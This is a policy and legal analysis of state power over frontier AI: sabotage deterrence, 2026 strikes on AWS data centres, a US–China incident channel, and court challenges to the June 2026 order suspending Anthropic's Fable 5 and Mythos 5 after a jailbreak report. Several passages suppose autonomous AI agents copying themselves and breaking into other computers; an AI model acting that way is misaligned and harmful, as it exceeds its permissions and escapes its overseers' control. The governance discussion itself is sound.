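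The most serious objection to sabotage is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between them, and that states have typically used sabotage in wartime. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* reports that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It replies that seeking total dominance through AI is the coercive act, and that sabotage would preserve a balance of power.

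Both sides of this argument assume that a government can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary competition. The threat of limited sabotage might restrain a reckless rival if governments can make that distinction. Otherwise, each government may fear an attack over work it considers harmless and rush to finish before the other strikes. The law is clearer, because preventing a future imbalance of power is not self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

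In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose a strategy that relies less on threats. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone down. This reduces the pressure to strike first, but does little about a system that its own developer cannot control.

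### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

In early March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The US military used AWS for some of its work, including running the Claude model, but nobody has publicly established whether the strikes interrupted that work.

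The attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. AWS reported damage to buildings and power supplies, and water damage from firefighting. In April the loss of a second group of data centres took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September AWS admitted that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

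Knocking out some of a data centre's chillers is enough to disable it, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, so a military evidently doesn't need to destroy every server. But most AWS customers had moved their work elsewhere before the Bahrain region failed. A developer with copies of its model in other countries could do the same, so a strike might delay a training run without removing the danger.

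The Times of Israel reports in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* that the Emirates are also considering spreading a large AI project over several sites and building parts of it underground. That would make the project harder to destroy and, if other countries did the same, weaken the threat on which MAIM depends. It would also go against the plan's advice to keep data centres exposed but away from civilians. The strikes provide no evidence about whether an attack in peacetime would escalate, because Iran was already at war. But they make it harder to assume that an attack on commercial computers would affect only the intended target.

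### Hotlines and joint investigations

Governments can reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by agreeing to warn each other and to investigate together. Swedish monitors detected the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 before the Soviet Union admitted it. Five months after the disaster, countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to notify others if a radioactive release may cross its borders and affect their safety. An equivalent for AI could require governments to warn each other when an agent may have entered foreign systems, even before anyone knows how serious the breach is.

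Joint investigations have a precedent. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. They killed two fishermen, and Britain prepared for war. The two governments instead agreed to an international inquiry, which found no justification for the shooting, and Russia paid about £66,000. A joint inquiry suits a cross-border AI accident because the injured state has the damaged computers and the foreign developer has the agent's logs. Investigators would still have to protect trade secrets and details of security flaws, and a government might refuse to share logs from a military system.

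American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the idea emerged at a meeting in Woodside, California, but talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of a channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

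On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the matching Chinese statement, which uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

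Neither statement defined an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A Chinese or American equivalent of the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but might produce so many notices that officials stop reading them.

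Triolo adds that both countries would first need to require their own developers to report serious incidents, and would need technical staff to handle the notices. A government can't warn another about an incident its companies have hidden from it. The American rules for national reporting are still incomplete, so the obstacle is practical as well as diplomatic.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Routine exchanges about small incidents would let officials test the procedure and get to know their counterparts. They would also give each side some basis for judging whether a warning was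 honest.

Progress since September has been modest. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

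On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, a move the Chinese government opposed. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

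By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working or that the dialogue's November session had taken place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

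## The rights of developers against the state

A developer can do little in court about sabotage by a foreign state, but it can sue its own government over a shutdown or takeover. In the United States it can argue that officials lacked the authority to act, denied it a fair hearing, took its property without paying, or restricted its speech. The argument about authority looked strongest, and the one about property weakest, against the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments.

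### Whether officials have the authority

American officials need authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to give a company orders. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no such authority. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case, in an opinion courts still rely on, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who took over an AI developer without a statute would probably lose under this approach, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse.

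In June the government claimed statutory authority in a letter to Anthropic. The government has not published the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter cites a rule on military-intelligence users from a group of countries that includes China and Russia, but it applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent. It also cites a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

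Using a model may not be an export. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States, but a Fable 5 user sends prompts and gets answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that in 2016 it said potential access to technology does not count as a release. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable 5's answers (distillation), so access eventually gives them the technology. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code.

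*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority plausible, depending on what the order covered. Model weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so restricting them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Particular answers, such as help with a cyberweapon, might also count as technology. A ban on all foreign access is harder to justify. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

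Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. This doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against the president's emergency tariffs (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The doctrine fits the June order fairly well, since Congress passed the export law before companies sold access to large language models. However, courts usually give the government more leeway on national security.

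Even with statutory authority, an agency normally has to give good reasons. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. But the drilling companies gained little, as Perez recounts. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction covered only the first moratorium. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

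Even the best challenge to the June order was far from certain to succeed. The reasons for the order were thinner than those the Interior Department gave in Hornbeck's case, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company therefore has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that they reasoned badly. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims that an agency exceeded its powers, when ordinary review is unavailable, to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football.

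### A fair hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government end a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. Courts still use the test from that case to decide how much procedure the government owes. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest in acting quickly and cheaply.

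An order to halt a spreading AI agent would probably pass this test even if the developer got no hearing beforehand. Delay could let the agent copy itself, whereas the order would mainly cost the developer revenue. The risk of a mistake is high because there is no agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous to run, but a hearing soon afterwards could correct most mistakes.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a coal mine on the spot, before any hearing, if they found an immediate danger to the public or significant, imminent harm to the environment. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the closure lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine. The Court ruled this way partly because the law's criteria were specific enough to limit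 mistakes. In 1908 it had already let Chicago destroy poultry the city considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing.

The June order had few of the features that led the court to uphold the mining law. The letter barely described the security concern, as Anthropic complained, and the government had published no criteria for when a model was too dangerous. According to Legion's complaint, as described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company faced civil and criminal penalties if it missed the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic could apply for an export licence, but the government usually has up to 90 days to decide such applications, while a mine operator had to wait five days. Marcus Burnside, a lawyer writing on his firm's website, thought a due-process challenge was almost certain.

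The government could reasonably reply that Anthropic had some warning and a chance to respond. Rozenshtein cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Even if that is correct, Anthropic apparently had no written case to respond to. A court that agreed with Anthropic might have ordered only a better hearing, which would not have brought the models back immediately.

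### Property and compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement nearly always applies when the government physically takes something and keeps it. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisin growers who had to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court had already accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. If the government copied a developer's weights and ran the model itself, it would probably have to pay.

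A developer that has to shut a model down still owns it, so its claim to compensation is weaker than if the government had taken it. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld New York's refusal to let a railway company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Court considered the owner's financial loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. Under this test, Anthropic would have had a weak claim in June, because it lost two models for 19 days and continued to sell others. In 2002 the Court held that even a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.

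A developer whose model is permanently shut down probably could not claim compensation under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), because a model is much more like other commercial property than like land. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned him from building on them. The Court held that a regulation that destroys all of the land's economic value generally requires compensation. But it limited this holding to land, and warned that owners of other commercial property should expect that new regulations may make it worthless.

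The government's position is stronger still when the property is dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order the destruction of red cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to apple crops, without paying for the trees' value. In *Lucas*, it said that the owner of a nuclear plant found to stand on an earthquake fault would not be entitled to payment if the government ordered the plant's removal. By the same logic, a government could probably make a developer delete a model that kept attacking other people's computers, without paying for it.

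A developer that loses money when the government orders a shutdown over a false alarm may be unable to recover it. A lawful order usually isn't a taking that requires compensation. If officials had no authority to issue the order, a court can cancel it, but the federal government rarely has to pay damages for lost revenue.

### Speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech problems as the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required a licence. An appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, holding that his source code was speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

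Later courts have accepted that code can be speech but still let governments restrict what it does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program, because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read.

A model's answers are more like speech, but the law on them is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Users might also claim a right to receive information, regardless of who or what produced it.

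The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 suggests how a court might treat a shutdown that did affect speech. The Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress was concerned about China collecting Americans' data, not about what people posted. When a law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to what people say, the government must show an important interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. The June order would have met the first requirement more easily than the second, because it was aimed at hacking but also stopped foreign nationals from using the models for unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

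A developer could also argue that an order is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. A judge allowed one in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979) against a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. An order against publishing a model's weights would be the closest equivalent, and it too would lose much of its justification once a comparable model was available elsewhere.

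None of this would help a developer much when its AI agent is breaking into servers, because stopping a break-in restricts conduct rather than speech, even if the agent breaks in by writing code.

The government also may not use its powers to punish a company for its opinions. A federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. EFF thought the June order might be another attempt to punish the company, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. This suggests retaliation, but the order came from a different department and followed a specific report of a jailbreak. To prove retaliation, Anthropic would probably have needed internal emails, which it could hardly have obtained within 19 days.

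### Similar rights in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, expression and the freedom to run a business, but allows proportionate limits on them. It also gives people and companies a right to respond before an EU authority acts against them. Under the product-safety rules that the AI Act adopts, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority issues an order. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

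European judges are strict about secret evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of terrorism, because the EU had never disclosed the evidence against him. They accept precaution more readily than the judge in *Hornbeck* did. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though scientists had not established that it endangered people. The court still required the authorities to make as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. A company can claim damages for an unlawful EU order only if the breach was sufficiently serious.

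### Why no court ruled on the June order

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, probably because it had a good chance of getting the models back before a court would rule and was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the order would survive a challenge, partly because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. But this prediction depended on Anthropic suing.

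Legion LegalTech sued the United States on 23 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the California company makes software for lawyers, relies on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It asked a judge to cancel the shutdown order and planned to ask for a temporary block during the case. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

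Fable 5 was available worldwide again eight days after Legion filed its complaint. Courts normally dismiss a challenge once the order has been lifted, because there is nothing left to cancel. They make an exception for disputes that always end before a court can rule, but Legion would have had to show that it could reasonably expect to face another such order. A government can therefore use an order to pressure a company and avoid a ruling by lifting it before a judge decides.

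### How likely the danger must be

A lawful order can still be a bad idea. As with partial and full shutdowns, a stop is worthwhile if *p* > *C*/(*sH*), where *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *C* the loss caused by stopping, *s* the share of the harm that a stop would avert and *H* the size of that harm.

Suppose stopping an AI system would cost $200 million and avert half the harm it might cause. The government should stop it if the chance of a $10 billion harm is above 4%, or if the chance of a $1 billion harm is above 40%.

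Both figures are below the usual standard in a civil trial, where a claim must be more likely true than not. Holding the government to that standard would forbid some worthwhile stops. But if officials acted every time the chance was 4%, about 24 out of 25 orders would be false alarms. Those 25 orders would cost $5 billion, the same as the harm they would avert on average.

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 concerned *s*, the share of the harm that a stop would avert. If other public models can find the same flaws, an attacker who loses Fable 5 can switch to one of them, so a stop would avert less harm. If it would avert only 5% of a $10 billion harm, the threshold rises from 4% to 40%.

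The length of an order also matters. If a shutdown costs $10 million a day, a 20-day order, about as long as the June one, costs $200 million. A three-day order costs $30 million, so it would be worthwhile if the probability of harm were above 0.6% and it averted the same share of that harm. It may avert less, because some threats last longer than three days, but it gives investigators time to find out whether the threat is real.

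The formula leaves out things that are hard to price. To include deaths, officials have to put a dollar value on each one. The US transport department uses about $13 million for each life saved, so an attack that killed 1,000 people would count as a $13 billion loss. A shutdown can also cause deaths if a hospital depends on the system, and many people would consider a death caused by a government order worse than one the government failed to prevent.

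The formula also omits the damage from abuse of power. If a government stops one developer because it dislikes the company's politics, others may become afraid to criticise the government, and that harm isn't counted when each order is assessed on its own.

The people who estimate the probability of harm have interests of their own. Officials may overstate the danger because they may lose their jobs if they ignore a real threat, while the cost of a needless stop falls mostly on others. Suppose they put the chance at 5% when it is really 1%, and the harm would be $10 billion. They would order a stop that costs $200 million to avert an expected $50 million in harm. Informants can also be biased. Rozenshtein and Rasser both mention reports that the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computers. Rasser also describes Amazon as a competitor.

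### Safeguards that allow quick action

A law could correct for some of these errors without making officials wait. Most of the following safeguards apply only after an emergency order takes effect.

| Safeguard | Precedent or proposal | Delay before the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Emergency orders under the Clean Air Act last up to 60 days | None | Officials can issue the same order again |
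| Written reasons | Rasser proposes a full written determination within 30 days | None, if a short statement comes with the order | Officials may be too vague for anyone to check |
| Secret evidence shown to a judge | American judges read classified evidence when groups contest being listed as terrorists | None, if the judge reads it afterwards | The developer cannot answer what it has not seen |
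| Independent technical review | Rasser proposes an emergency review within 72 hours | Up to three days, if the review comes first | It needs experts the government mostly lacks |
| Restart conditions | Airlines had to install approved software before the 737 MAX could fly again | None | Nobody can completely fix some faults, such as jailbreaks |
| Compensation for wrongful orders | Companies that win temporary injunctions usually post a bond; the US government does not have to | None | Officials may hesitate for fear of the bill |

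A time limit is probably the most useful safeguard, because officials must justify the order again even if the developer is afraid to sue. But a time limit works badly on its own, as the second drilling moratorium showed. Perez therefore wants an order to expire unless officials show again that it is necessary. He would also require them to state who can certify that the system is safe to restart.

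For the review to matter, a judge needs to see the secret evidence soon. American surveillance law offers a model. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise wiretaps on a suspected foreign spy immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court normally hears only the government, so it is poorly suited to deciding a technical dispute. Britain partly solves this problem with special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers. They see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected, but generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person. In an AI case, the advocate would also need help from an engineer with security clearance.

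Independent reviewers would have been especially useful in June, when the two sides disagreed about basic facts. Rasser suggests a scale that matches the remedy to the danger, with a repair and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak and an emergency order for an acute threat. Anthropic's account of the flaw in Fable 5 would put it at the bottom of this scale. Sacks said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work, which would put it near the top. The scale is useful only if someone trustworthy can determine which account is right.

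Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because reviewers would check one claimed flaw against tests from before the model's release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, has done more than 40 evaluations. But he says it has only about 30 staff, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its director at will, even though reviewers might have to question the secretary's own order. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its budget.

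If courts decide that a model's answers are speech, some of these safeguards may become compulsory. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either approve a film or go to court quickly, and must prove there that the film is not protected speech. A licensing system for AI models could face similar requirements.

Compensation is the hardest safeguard to design. At a 4% threshold, nearly all justified orders would turn out to be false alarms, so a false alarm doesn't prove that an order was wrongful. If the government paid for every false alarm, officials might stop acting on such odds. If it paid only when officials had no reasonable basis or acted from spite, developers would bear the cost of honest mistakes, but the government would still have a financial reason not to use the power as a punishment. The second rule seems better for a company that can absorb the loss. A small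 customer such as Legion might need a separate fund, since it had no part in creating the danger.

### Speed and the fear of misuse

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting first. If officials conclude that a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access and judge the technical merits later. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, because it lasted little more than a weekend, and a 72-hour review that began with the first break-in would have finished after the agents had left. Supporters of acting first can add that a developer's lawyers may use every procedural step to delay, and that officials who expect a lawsuit may wait for proof they cannot get in time.

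This is a strong argument against requiring a hearing before an emergency stop, but a weak one against requiring a hearing afterwards, written reasons or an expiry date.

People who fear misuse point to how the June order came about. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, objects that the government used export controls selectively on a company it disliked, with no published criteria. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, still calls export-control authority "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Even Hugging Face's chief executive stopped short of supporting a bill to let the government throttle or shut down AI systems, The New York Sun reports. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to the technology itself, arguing that a mandatory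 switch would lead to disaster.

Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government legal power to block dangerous releases, backed by fines tied to worldwide revenue, with safeguards against misuse. Rasser argues that a statutory agency would be harder to manipulate than the present arrangement, in which a company can privately take a complaint about a competitor to a cabinet secretary. He is probably right if the agency is independent, but if the president can dismiss its head at will, the statute might mainly give political orders a better legal basis.

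Safeguards that come afterwards also don't undo the threat, because a company that depends on one product may give in on an unrelated matter before a judge reviews the case. How much review is required before an order should therefore depend on what a few days' delay would risk. If an agent is already breaking into other people's computers, officials should be able to stop it immediately and explain themselves to a judge within days. There is less reason to skip prior review for a reported weakness in a public chatbot that nobody has shown to have caused harm. According to Rasser, about 24 hours passed between Amazon's warning and the June order, so a 72-hour review would have delayed the order by roughly two days. On what the government has made public, that short delay would have been justified to find out whether the jailbreak was serious.
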